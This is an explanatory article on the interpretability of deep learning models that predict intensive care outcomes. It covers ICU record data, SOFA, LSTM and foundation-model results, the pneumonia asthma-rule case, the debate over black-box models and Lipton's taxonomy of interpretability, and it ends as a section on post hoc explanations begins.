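# Interpretability of deep learning models that predict outcomes in intensive care

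## How deep learning predicts outcomes from intensive care data

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats hospital patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Its monitors, ventilators and laboratory tests produce a lot of data about each patient, and the hospital stores much of it in an electronic health record (EHR), a digital record of the patient's measurements, tests, drugs and notes. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained deep learning models on these records to predict death, recognise diagnoses and warn of deterioration. Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which data pass through several layers of simple arithmetic. A computer adjusts the thousands or millions of numbers that control this arithmetic until the outputs fit past cases. The predictions are often accurate, but the arithmetic behind them is very hard for a person to follow, and researchers disagree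 about whether that should rule out using the models in patient care. Most of them say the models lack interpretability, though the word has more than one meaning.

### What the record contains

*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the ICU record at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Bedside staff chart vital signs and other observations with the time of each. The system logs every procedure, such as mechanical ventilation, and every infusion with its start, end, rate and amount. Laboratory results, microbiology cultures, drug orders and billing codes come from the hospital's wider systems. The record also includes discharge summaries and radiology reports as free text.

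How often an entry appears depends on the measurement, the hospital and the hour. A database from Bern University Hospital in Switzerland has an entry every two minutes. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) point out in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* that staff elsewhere may chart heart rate every few minutes during a resuscitation and every few hours overnight, and may order a given blood test twice in a day or never. In *PULSE-ICU*, Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025) counted an average of 1,795 entries per stay across 57,726 stays in Boston. The database contained 951 kinds of entry, but a typical patient had only 154 of them.

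Hospitals also differ in which measurements are missing from their records. Uddin and colleagues found a result for lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, in 68% of their Boston stays but in only 36% of stays at 205 other American hospitals. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016) showed in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* that such gaps are not random, since how often a variable goes unmeasured correlates with death and with diagnosis.

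### Severity scores and logistic regression

Long before deep learning, doctors used such data to calculate severity scores, which rate how ill a patient is by assigning points to a few measurements. The best known is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) of 1996, which gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems, for a total between 0 and 24. For example, a low platelet count adds points for blood clotting, and a high bilirubin level adds points for the liver. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, stress that SOFA's designers meant it to describe organ failure, not to predict anything. People still use it for prediction because the total correlates fairly well with the risk of death.

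Predictive accuracy is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports an AUC for death of 0.79 for the 2025 revision of SOFA and 0.77 for the original.

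Logistic regression lets the data set the points. It multiplies each input $x_k$ by a weight $w_k$, adds up the results with a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots)}}$$

Each weight is easy to interpret. If the weight on a measurement is 0.7, raising that measurement by one unit while holding the others fixed roughly doubles the odds of the outcome, because $e^{0.7}$ is about 2. A clinician can therefore inspect a weight and dispute it.

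Logistic regression needs the same list of inputs for every patient, but an ICU stay produces time series that vary in length and are sampled unevenly. Researchers therefore first summarize the data as engineered features, such as the lowest blood pressure of the stay or the slope of heart rate over 12 hours. Choosing these features takes clinical knowledge, and researchers hoped deep learning would remove the need to engineer them.

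### A study of 10,401 children's stays

Lipton, Elkan and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks*, put the promise to the test. They took 10,401 episodes from the pediatric ICU at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, lasting from 12 hours to several months. Each episode had 13 variables:

- from the circulation, heart rate, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, and capillary refill
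- from breathing, respiratory rate, blood oxygen saturation, exhaled carbon dioxide, and the fraction of oxygen in the air supplied
- body temperature, blood glucose, blood pH, urine output, and a coma score

The task was to identify which of 128 diagnoses applied, and more than one could apply. The attending physicians had recorded the diagnoses during or shortly after the stay.

The paper calls its input "raw time series", which in this field means measurements given to a model with little processing. The researchers still averaged each variable within every hour. They filled empty hours with the nearest earlier or later reading, and where a child had no reading of a variable, they inserted a value that experts considered normal. They then rescaled all values to between 0 and 1 and adjusted heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure for age and sex. Filling an hour with a later reading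 gives the model information from after that hour, which the researchers thought acceptable for labelling a finished episode but not for forecasting. They also acknowledged that their pipeline discarded the timing of measurements and made it harder to distinguish a normal result from a missing one.

### From a weighted sum to an LSTM

A neural network is built from layers of weighted sums like the one in logistic regression. Each unit in the first layer computes its own weighted sum of all the inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Units in the next layer do the same to the first layer's outputs, and the final layer produces probabilities. The nonlinear function lets the network represent combinations that nobody specified, such as a fast heart rate that matters only when blood pressure is low. Without it, the layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. In the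 Los Angeles study, the plain version, a feedforward network, had three layers of 300 units. Its strongest form took 143 engineered features as input, 11 for each of the 13 variables.

A feedforward network still needs an input of fixed size. A recurrent network can handle stays of any length because it processes them one hour at a time. It keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state. Every hour, it uses the same weights to compute a new hidden state from the old one and the latest 13 readings. Lipton and colleagues used long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design from 1997 that adds a second list, the cell state, to store information for longer.

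At hour $t$ the network first computes a candidate value for each cell, $g^{(t)}$, from the new readings $x^{(t)}$ and the previous hidden state $h^{(t-1)}$:

$$g^{(t)} = \tanh\left(W^{gx}x^{(t)} + W^{gh}h^{(t-1)} + b^{g}\right)$$

It then computes three "gates", numbers between 0 and 1, each from the same readings and the same hidden state but with weights of its own. The input gate $i$ sets how much of the candidate enters the cell, the forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old content stays, and the output gate $o$ sets how much of the cell shows in the new hidden state:

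$$s^{(t)} = g^{(t)} \odot i^{(t)} + s^{(t-1)} \odot f^{(t)}, \qquad h^{(t)} = \tanh\left(s^{(t)}\right) \odot o^{(t)}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication, so each cell's gates scale only that cell's values. Suppose a cell holds 0.5, its forget gate is 0.9 and its candidate is 0.8. The cell's new value is 0.61 if the input gate is 0.2, and 1.17 if the input gate is 0.9.

This is why a single weight has no clinical meaning. For example, the effect of the entry in $W^{gx}$ that connects heart rate to one cell depends on the input gate, which in turn depends on all 13 readings and on the hidden state from earlier hours. The forget gates of every later hour then shrink or preserve the effect, and a second layer of cells transforms it again before the network outputs a diagnosis. The same weight can raise the probability of sepsis for one child and lower it for another. The identity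 of a cell is also arbitrary, since swapping two cells along with all their connections changes no prediction. The best network in the study had two layers of 128 cells, with about 220,000 weights and constants in total. People call a model like this a black box because nobody can follow its route from input to output.

Two training techniques, dropout and target replication, mattered a good deal. Dropout switches off random units so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Target replication trained the network to predict the diagnoses at every hour as well as at the end, so the error signal did not have to travel back through hundreds of steps.

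The study reported both macro and micro AUC. Macro AUC is the average of the AUCs for the 128 diagnoses. Micro AUC pools every patient-diagnosis pair into one ranking, so a model can raise its score just by rating common diagnoses above rare ones. Ranking diagnoses by frequency alone, in the same order for every patient, already gives a micro AUC of 0.713.

| Model | Input | Micro AUC | Macro AUC |
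|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each diagnosis | none | 0.7128 | 0.5 |
| Logistic regression | first and last six hours | 0.8122 | 0.7404 |
| Logistic regression | expert features | 0.8285 | 0.7644 |
| Feedforward network | first and last six hours | 0.8375 | 0.7770 |
| Feedforward network | expert features | 0.8551 | 0.8030 |
| LSTM, basic | hourly series | 0.8241 | 0.7573 |
| LSTM, dropout and target replication | hourly series | 0.8560 | 0.8075 |

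The best LSTM reached a micro AUC of 0.856, which was 0.0009 above the feedforward network's 0.855. The test set was a tenth of the data, about 1,040 episodes, so a different random split could easily have reversed that difference. The LSTM's lead over logistic regression on expert features, which scored 0.829, is more substantial. But the basic LSTM scored below that same logistic regression, so the architecture alone did not produce the gain. The study supports the conclusion that a network given hourly series can match one given features designed by experts. The LSTM did much better on intracranial hypertension and the feedforward network on septic shock, and taking the higher of their two predictions raised the micro AUC to 0.864.

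The model was only modestly useful as a diagnostic aid. Children in the test set had 2.3 recorded diagnoses on average, and a hypothetical shortlist of the ten most likely diagnoses for each child would have contained about 1.2 of them.

### Transformers and foundation models

Much of the later work tried to undo the preprocessing. Che and colleagues built GRU-D, a recurrent network that takes in each variable's value, a marker for whether it was measured, and the time since its last reading. As a reading gets older, the network gradually moves it towards the variable's average, at a rate it learns from the data.

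Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, process the whole sequence at once instead of hour by hour. For each entry, a transformer computes a relevance score against every other entry, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to form a weighted average. Each layer repeats this step, called "attention". The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length, so 1,795 entries require about 3.2 million comparisons each time. PULSE-ICU, built by Jang and colleagues, keeps the computation manageable by limiting which entries it compares. It takes in each event with its identity, value, unit and time, so the data need no hourly averaging.

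PULSE-ICU is also a foundation model, meaning that it first trains on many records without targeting a particular outcome and then adapts to many tasks. In the first phase, the network learns to fill in events and values that have been hidden from it. After adaptation, the model used data from the first 24 hours of a stay to predict death in hospital with an AUC of 0.887 and death in the ICU with an AUC of 0.932. It predicted readmission within 30 days much less well, with an AUC of 0.675.

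Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, borrowed more directly from language models. They turned each stay into a string of tokens from a vocabulary of 1,344. For example, an arterial oxygen saturation in the lowest tenth of all such results becomes one token. Their network, with 76.9 million parameters, learned to predict the next token across 122,251 ICU hospitalizations in three health systems. To predict an outcome, they cut the string at 24 hours and fed the network's internal summary of it to an ordinary logistic regression. This last step is as readable as any logistic regression, but its inputs are about a thousand numbers that don't correspond to anything a clinician could name.

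Averaged over 12 outcomes, the foundation model reached an AUC of 0.810 when the researchers trained and tested it in the same health system, compared with 0.793 for LightGBM, a method that adds up many small decision trees. When they tested the models in a different health system, the foundation model's AUC fell to 0.785 and LightGBM's to 0.715. This smaller drop may be the strongest practical argument for the newer models.

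Training sets are growing. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* describes ICareFM, which was first trained on 650,000 stays in the United States, Europe and China. Fuchs (2026) reports that the collection had passed 1.1 million stays by August 2026, and that a version of the model adapted to one German hospital outperformed models trained there on more than 60,000 local stays. Other groups train models directly on monitor signals rather than on health records. *A Cardiorespiratory Foundation Model Pretrained on Ten Physiological Signals* (2026) covers both operating rooms and intensive care.

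Newer methods do not always predict better. Uddin and colleagues compared several generations of methods for predicting which patients still in the ICU after 48 hours would later die in hospital. On Boston patients from about 2020 to 2022, their network, which represents a stay as a web of linked measurements, had an AUC of 0.896, and GRU-D had 0.892. Gradient boosting, another sum of small decision trees, scored slightly higher than both. All of them scored far higher than SOFA, whose AUC was 0.159 below the new network's, but SOFA used only the first day's data and the others used two days.

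Most of this research uses one database, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care (MIMIC). Jang and colleagues tabulated eight earlier ICU foundation models, all of which used some version of it. MIMIC began as a collection of monitor signals from just over 90 patients. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) released the current version, *MIMIC-IV*, which covers 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022. All of the data comes from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, and its makers left it uncleaned so that it would resemble real hospital data. Researchers can use it after taking a short training course and signing an agreement. To test a finished model on patients from other hospitals, a step called external validation, researchers usually use the eICU database, which covers about 200,000 stays at 208 American hospitals.

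### Calibration, and the step from prediction to treatment

A good AUC can be misleading if a model's inputs include information that is unavailable at the time of prediction. An earlier version of Uddin and colleagues' model used the total length of the ICU stay, which is not known until the patient leaves. When they removed this input, the AUC fell from 0.853 to 0.834, although they also changed the scaling of some inputs at the same time.

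AUC also measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so halving every predicted probability leaves it unchanged. Yet a family told that the risk is 10% when it is 20% has been badly informed. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% die. Uddin and colleagues trained their network on batches with roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivors, although only 13% of the patients died, so its raw probabilities were much too high. A correction fitted on other Boston patients solved this in Boston. At the 205 outside hospitals, the corrected predictions were still too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.72, where 1 is ideal. The AUC of a single trained network averaged 0.809 there. The researchers concluded that any new hospital would first have to recalibrate the model on its own patients.

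Suppose a hospital did so and then raised an alert for the 10% of patients at highest risk. In the outside data, these alerts would have covered 40% of the deaths, and 48% of the flagged patients died. Uddin and colleagues say that their results cannot establish whether the alerts would have saved anyone.

A mortality model estimates how often similar patients died under the care they actually received. Recommending a treatment requires knowing what would happen to this patient with it and without it, but the record contains only one of those outcomes. Two patients may both have a predicted risk of 40%, one because of a bleed that a surgeon could stop and the other because of a cancer that nobody can treat, so they need different care. A drug's association with survival doesn't reliably show whether it helps, since doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest people. None of the models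 described here was built to choose treatments, but seeing a predicted risk is bound to influence the clinicians who do.

### The disagreement

People disagree about what clinicians should require before relying on such a figure. Some hold that no model should guide care until people know what it is doing, because a model with a high AUC may have learned a pattern that would harm patients if anyone acted on it. Zachary Lipton, the first author of the Los Angeles study, replies that "interpretable" has several meanings and that the demand is empty until someone picks one. He is equally doubtful about the available methods for explaining black boxes. Others think a model should be trusted on the same basis as a drug, through testing on new patients rather than explanation. The disagreement is partly about words and values, but much of it is about facts: what the models pick up from the record,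 whether a readable model would predict less well, whether explanations match the calculations they are meant to explain, and whether doctors make better decisions after seeing them.

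## The case against trusting a model whose reasoning is hidden

The strictest critics of black-box models hold that no test score can justify using one on patients. In his talk *Transparent ML* (2017), Rich Caruana, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft, asked his audience to imagine a model trained on a million patients, with thousands of good clinical inputs and an AUC of 0.95 on test data. He said it would still be unsafe, because a "human expert MUST be able to understand and edit model before use".

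His reason is that a model learns whatever patterns help to predict outcomes in past records, including those created by how hospitals treated people. A model that relies on these patterns will still do well when tested on more patients from the same records. The patterns become dangerous once doctors act on the predictions, because the treatment then changes. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of reasoning from physiology, warns that "Black boxes fail silently". A model that works in one population may fail badly in another, and nobody notices until a patient is harmed. Yet even this paper grants that refusing to use a tool that predicts sepsis early, merely because its workings are obscure, is often the wrong practical choice.

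### Three things people may not know

Critics who object that "we do not know what the model is doing" may mean any of three kinds of ignorance.

People may not know which inputs a prediction depends on. In *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) describe a model that used an earlier version of the Boston ICU database to predict hospital deaths from many variables, which its developers had not selected beforehand. A closer look showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. The association is real, since people tend to call a priest when they expect a patient to die. But staff learn little from it that they don't already know, and the predictions would go wrong if visiting habits changed.

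People may know which inputs are important without knowing how the model combines them. A list of influential inputs may rank asthma highly without showing whether asthma raises or lowers the predicted risk. The direction can also vary between patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) found such a case when they modelled deaths from pneumonia in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The part of the risk that depended on age and cancer together fell with age among patients with cancer but rose with age among those without it.

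People may also not know whether the same reasons will hold for the next patient. The effect of a reading in an LSTM depends on its context, so an explanation that is right for one child may not apply to another. Retraining adds to the uncertainty because, as *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* points out, learning algorithms are very sensitive to small changes in the training data, even to the order of the records. Nobody can predict from the data alone what the finished model will be like.

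Critics of hidden reasoning may have different problems in mind, and these need different remedies. A ranking of inputs shows which ones matter to the model but not how it combines them. A formula that a doctor can read shows both, but it can still fail in a hospital with different practices.

### The pneumonia project and the asthma rule

The critics' best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. Hospital care was expensive and most pneumonia patients recovered, so the researchers wanted to find out which patients could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adult inpatients at 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Each model used some or all of 46 facts about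 a patient, such as age, breathing rate, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma.

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a method that learned rules anyone could read, such as predicting low risk if a patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5. When the rules that applied to a patient disagreed, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side and chose the side with the larger total.

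According to Caruana and colleagues, this program learned from one of the project's datasets that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often. A model that used this pattern to decide who could go home would have sent home patients who needed that care.

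In the 2015 account, the rule learner and logistic regression had both learned the misleading pattern about asthma. The researchers reasoned that if the rule learner had picked it up, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". The paper describes no test of this inference. A simple test would be to give the network the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and compare the two predicted risks. But someone would already have to suspect asthma to run that test, and the researchers suspected it because they could read the rule.

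The researchers rejected the networks because they feared errors they had not thought of. They knew several possible repairs for the asthma error, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without the asthmatic patients. But if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home. The team could not list such problems because it had no way to read the network. It decided to use only models that people could understand, and chose logistic regression, where correcting the asthma error meant changing one weight from negative to positive or to zero.

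The 1995 and 1997 papers do not mention the asthma rule, so the story depends on an account written about twenty years later, although Caruana had worked on the original project. In 1997, however, Cooper and colleagues did call the black-box nature of neural networks a weakness, because it was hard to inspect a trained network or to add medical knowledge that the data lacked.

The team also gave up less accuracy than the commonly cited figures suggest. Caruana and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network against 0.77 for logistic regression. Those figures match the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used a smaller dataset of 2,287 patients. Its models predicted a broader outcome than death alone, counting death within 30 days, a severe complication, or emergency admission to intensive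 care. Only 79 of the 686 test patients had such an outcome. The rule learner's AUC of 0.851 was not statistically significantly different from the network's 0.863. Logistic regression did unusually badly. Its AUC fell from 0.828 with 1,200 training patients to 0.774 with 1,601, and the researchers suspected that the way they chose variables was the cause. On the larger dataset of 14,199 patients, the network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02.

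### Errors that a test set rewards

The asthma case supports the critics' strongest argument, that errors are harder to detect when a model's reasoning is hidden. The researchers had picked their test patients at random from the same hospitals as the training patients. Asthmatics in the test set had therefore received the same intensive treatment and survived at the same high rate, so rating them as low risk improved a model's score. A larger test set of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake.

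The project's researchers knew in general terms that this could happen. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that their data came only from inpatients. Using the model to choose who could stay at home meant assuming that people who rarely died in hospital would do equally well outside it. That assumption fails for asthmatics, and the researchers could see this from the readable rule but not from their published caveat alone.

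The critics' own evidence supports an obvious objection. Logistic regression, which is about as readable as a model can be, also wrongly learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The error came from the records, so choosing a transparent model did not prevent it. Transparency only gave people a chance to notice the error, and they noticed it because they already knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia.

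People can miss suspicious patterns even in a readable model. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a newer kind of readable model. It gives each input its own curve, adds a few terms for pairs of inputs, and sums the results, so people can inspect each curve separately. The asthma effect appeared again, and the curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause, earlier or more aggressive treatment, and recommended investigating it. The 1990s team had missed both of these additional patterns, even though it had readable models of the same patients. Part of the reason may be the number of rules, since a single rule set in the 1997 comparison contained between 90 and 427.

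Other curves were harder to judge. The predicted risk jumped slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Changes in activity or health insurance after retirement might explain the first jump. The second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it may be an accident of the model. Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether these explanations were right. Medical knowledge is useful for spotting patterns that contradict it, but much less useful for spotting false patterns that look sensible. It may also lead a confident doctor to delete a surprising pattern that is true.

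Even the well-known fix to the asthma weight involves guesswork. Someone who changes the weight from negative to positive has to decide how large to make it, and these records contain no asthmatic patients treated at home whose outcomes could guide that choice.

The argument from error detection still holds, but in a more modest form than Caruana's slide suggests. A readable model lets an informed person catch some dangerous errors before any patient is harmed. With a network like the Los Angeles LSTM, that person has nothing comparable to read and must guess which errors to test for.

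### From a technical caveat to a public complaint

The complaint reached a wide audience in April 2017, when the journalist Will Knight published *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* in *MIT Technology Review*. One of his main examples was Deep Patient, a model that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had trained on the records of about 700,000 patients. It predicted many diseases and did surprisingly well with schizophrenia, which psychiatrists find very hard to predict. Joel Dudley, who led the team, told Knight that they could build such models but did not know how they worked.

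Dudley's admission was striking because it came from the builders, but it is evidence of ignorance, not harm. Knight reported no patient whom Deep Patient had misled. The admission also does not distinguish between the different things that people may not know about a model. The team understood the network's design and training, but could not say which signs in a patient's record pointed to schizophrenia, or whether those signs would mean the same in another hospital.

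In *Critical Care*, Abgrall and colleagues cite a survey in which 71% of ICU professionals were unsure whether AI could be used reliably in ICU decisions or thought it could not. They suggest that black-box models may be one reason, but acknowledge that some of the doubt may be ordinary wariness of anything new. Infectious disease doctors argue in *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence* that opacity makes it hard for clinicians to judge whether a prediction is plausible.

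*Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 417 studies from emergency and intensive care medicine. It concludes that safe use will require systems that are explainable and tested on new patients in advance, as well as good at prediction. It also lists poor data, poor fit with clinical work and gaps in training as obstacles. These other obstacles cast some doubt on a claim in *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which attributes mistrust of models to their being black boxes. That paper gives an estimate that only 5% of published models reach a prospective study, one that follows patients forward in time. Any of the obstacles Gao and colleagues list could also keep a model out of clinical use, even if its reasoning can be understood.

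### Responsibility, consent and the second opinion

One objection to opacity concerns responsibility, and it would stand even if the model made no hidden errors. Abgrall and colleagues ask how doctors can answer for a decision that rests on a model they do not fully understand. According to the sepsis paper, clinicians want to trace at least part of a tool's reasoning so that they keep their share of responsibility for the final decision. A doctor who recommends stopping life support has to defend the recommendation with facts about the patient rather than with a model's 90% prediction.

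Doctors are responsible for decisions based on blood tests even though they cannot explain how the laboratory's machine works, so responsibility cannot require understanding every instrument. But a lactate result is only one fact, which the doctor weighs against the others. A mortality model's predicted risk of death already reflects much of that weighing, which is the part of the work for which doctors are most clearly responsible. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021) therefore argue that interpretability should have primacy alongside empirical testing.

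Patients, or the relatives who speak for them, may also have a claim to reasons. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* describes a dispute over whether informed consent depends on explanations. Supporters argue that people can't make an autonomous choice about their care unless they can evaluate the probabilities they hear, and that this requires knowing which features mattered. Opponents answer that informed consent has never required knowing how a treatment works, and that many common drugs work in ways nobody understands. On diagnosis, the paper agrees with the opponents, arguing that a diagnosis made with a black box is no more of an obstacle to consent than a diagnosis of an "idiopathic" disease, which is one with no known cause.

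That comparison is weaker for a forecast of death. Suppose a family hears that the model estimates an 85% risk of death, and takes this as support for the doctors' view that treatment is futile. If much of that figure comes from the record of a priest's visit, it largely repeats the staff's own pessimism, and the family has good reason to want to know that before agreeing to anything.

Doctors find it hard to combine a model's prediction with their own observations when its reasoning is hidden. In *When should you admit*, Michael Fine, a physician on the pneumonia project, sensibly advises doctors to combine a related prediction model with their own judgment, because the model leaves out some factors in their decisions. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% risk of dying, which is odds of 1 to 4. The doctor notices that the patient looks exhausted, a sign that in general triples the odds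 of dying. If the sign is entirely new information, the odds become 3 to 4 and the risk about 43%. If the model's estimate already reflects the exhaustion through the breathing rate and blood gases, the risk is still 20%. A doctor who can't tell which inputs drove the estimate doesn't know where between 20% and 43% to settle.

Agreement between doctor and model is equally hard to interpret. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* argues that when a clinician and a language model reason from the same incomplete data, their agreement is not independent confirmation. The same applies to mortality models. A transparent model shows what the prediction has already taken into account, though the doctor still has to work out how much the agreement adds.

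### When a less accurate model may do more good

The philosopher Alex John London holds that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" when those models are less accurate, because the extra errors harm patients. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a blanket preference for accuracy can be lethal too.

A prediction helps a patient only if someone responds to it well, and that response depends on more than the model's accuracy. Some doctors want a tool mainly to direct their attention. In a study of pathologists, one participant said that software that marks suspicious areas on a slide "doesn't have to be very accurate", since the pathologist will look anyway. People also often reject an algorithm's advice even when they have watched it perform well. Research finds this "algorithm aversion" most often among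 experts in the field, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who perceive it as opaque.

A less accurate model could help more patients if doctors act on its warnings more often. In an invented example, 100 patients need a change of treatment. A black box identifies 90 of them, but doctors act on only half of its warnings, so 45 patients benefit. An interpretable model identifies 80, and doctors act on 70% of its warnings, so 56 benefit.

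Hatherley and colleagues make two claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first is that if doctors won't use black boxes, designers have a reason to build something else, even if the doctors are merely prejudiced. This is hard to dispute, but training or familiarity might remove the prejudice, in which case designers would no longer have that reason. The second, bolder claim is that doctors may be right to prefer a readable model because they will use its output better. Research on algorithm aversion supports this only indirectly. It shows that people tend to ignore opaque advice, but not that readable models help doctors follow good advice and overrule bad advice. If a readable model also made doctors more willing to accept its mistakes, the gain of 11 patients in the example could easily disappear. Only trials with clinicians can settle whether doctors make better use of readable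 models.

The argument also includes the assumption that making a model readable reduces its accuracy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes. If she is right, the case for readable models is easier to make. Hatherley and colleagues expect black boxes to bring patients substantial benefits and do not call for a ban. They think the risks may eventually fall far enough to justify using them.

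## Lipton's objection: "interpretable" has no single meaning

Critics who reject black-box models seldom say what would count as understanding one. Zachary Lipton, who had trained the Los Angeles LSTM, raised this problem in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a 2015 post on the website KDnuggets, and developed the post into an academic paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). He noted that researchers often called a model interpretable without defining the word. Either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, he argued, or the word was ill-defined and claims that used it only sounded scientific. After reading the literature, he concluded that the word was ill-defined. Researchers used it for several ideas, and a model could satisfy one of them while failing another.

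### What a test score leaves out

Researchers need only a model's predictions and the correct answers to calculate its test score. If that score covered everything people cared about, they would have no reason to ask for interpretability too, so Lipton concludes that they ask for it when the score leaves out something that will matter once the model is in use. For example, employers want hiring decisions to be ethical and legal as well as profitable, but nobody knows how to turn ethics into a number for a computer to maximize. The test scores in the pneumonia project likewise left out what would happen to a patient with asthma who was sent home.

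Lipton sorts what people hope to gain from interpretability into five aims: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

Trust could mean confidence that the model will predict well, but then good enough test results would supply it and interpretability would add nothing. It could mean that doctors feel at ease with a model they understand, whether or not understanding it does any good. Or it could mean willingness to let the model decide, which depends on which patients it gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose a doctor and a model each misjudge 10 patients in 100. If they misjudge the same 10, letting the model decide adds no errors, but if the model misjudges 10 patients whom the doctor would have judged correctly, the doctor should keep checking its predictions.

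Some people want to learn from a model what causes an outcome. But a model trained to predict only picks up associations, and an unrecorded factor may cause both the input and the outcome. Lipton accepts that interpreting a model can suggest hypotheses, as when a simple regression links thalidomide to birth defects, but scientists then have to test them.

Transferability means that a model keeps working when conditions change. Lipton's medical example is the asthma rule. His financial example is the American credit score, which the company FICO calculates with logistic regression, partly because it considers that method interpretable. Although the formula is readable, borrowers can still raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits, which does not make them more able to repay a loan.

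Informativeness matters when a person makes the decision and wants help with it. Lipton gives the example of a PhD student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper. Even a clever adviser doesn't help much by just naming a conference, because the student can't combine that answer with what she already knows. Similarly, a diagnostic model might be more helpful if it showed similar past cases, even if they revealed nothing about how it works.

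Lipton points out that a high AUC gives little assurance that a model does not discriminate by race. He adds that people affected by a decision should be able to contest it. For that, an explanation must make claims that someone could disprove, and there must be a way to change the decision if they do. He found that interpretability research had paid little attention to this.

A single technique may not serve all five aims. Showing a doctor similar patients might help the doctor explain a decision to a family, but it probably would not have exposed the asthma rule.

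### Three senses of transparency

Some researchers try to meet these aims with transparency. Lipton distinguishes three senses of transparency, which apply to the whole model, its parts and the way it was trained.

A model is simulatable if a person could work through its whole calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton thinks it can vary by only a few orders of magnitude because human patience is limited. Size therefore matters more than the type of model, and a regression with thousands of inputs may be harder to simulate than a small neural network. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a history of the field, counts linear models as interpretable but agrees that those with hundreds of features can hardly be called that.

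A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree may have hundreds of branches, but any one patient may follow a path of only eight questions, so a doctor could check a prediction without understanding the whole tree. The path can still mislead, because it may include redundant conditions, which make no difference to the prediction. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reports that a path can contain any number of them.

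Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A step in a decision tree might pick out all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a regression weight might express how strongly a measurement is associated with death. A person could understand every part of a model without being able to keep the whole model in mind.

Lipton warns that the weights of a linear model can look more meaningful than they are. For example, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. His 2015 post describes a model for diagnosing diabetes. One would expect high sugar intake to have a positive weight, but if the model also includes blood glucose, a much better predictor, the weight shifts to blood glucose.

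*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) demonstrates a related problem using mortality data. The researchers set up a case in which risk should depend only on age and body mass index. When they made the true relationship even moderately nonlinear, a linear model began to use irrelevant inputs to compensate for its poor fit. Someone reading its weights would learn something false about the patients, even though they understood the formula correctly. A sum of many decision trees is harder to read but stayed closer to the true pattern.

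Algorithmic transparency means that we understand the training procedure well enough to say what it will converge to. For a linear model, we can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data. This guarantee would reassure a hospital that planned to retrain its model every year. In 2016 Lipton could find no comparable guarantee for deep learning. He had remarked in his earlier post that people outside the field rarely mean this kind of transparency when they ask for an interpretable model. He also notes that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

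### Explanations produced after training

A post hoc explanation accounts for a trained model's prediction but does not have to describe how the model computed it. Lipton describes four kinds: text explanations, visualizations, local explanations and explanations by example.

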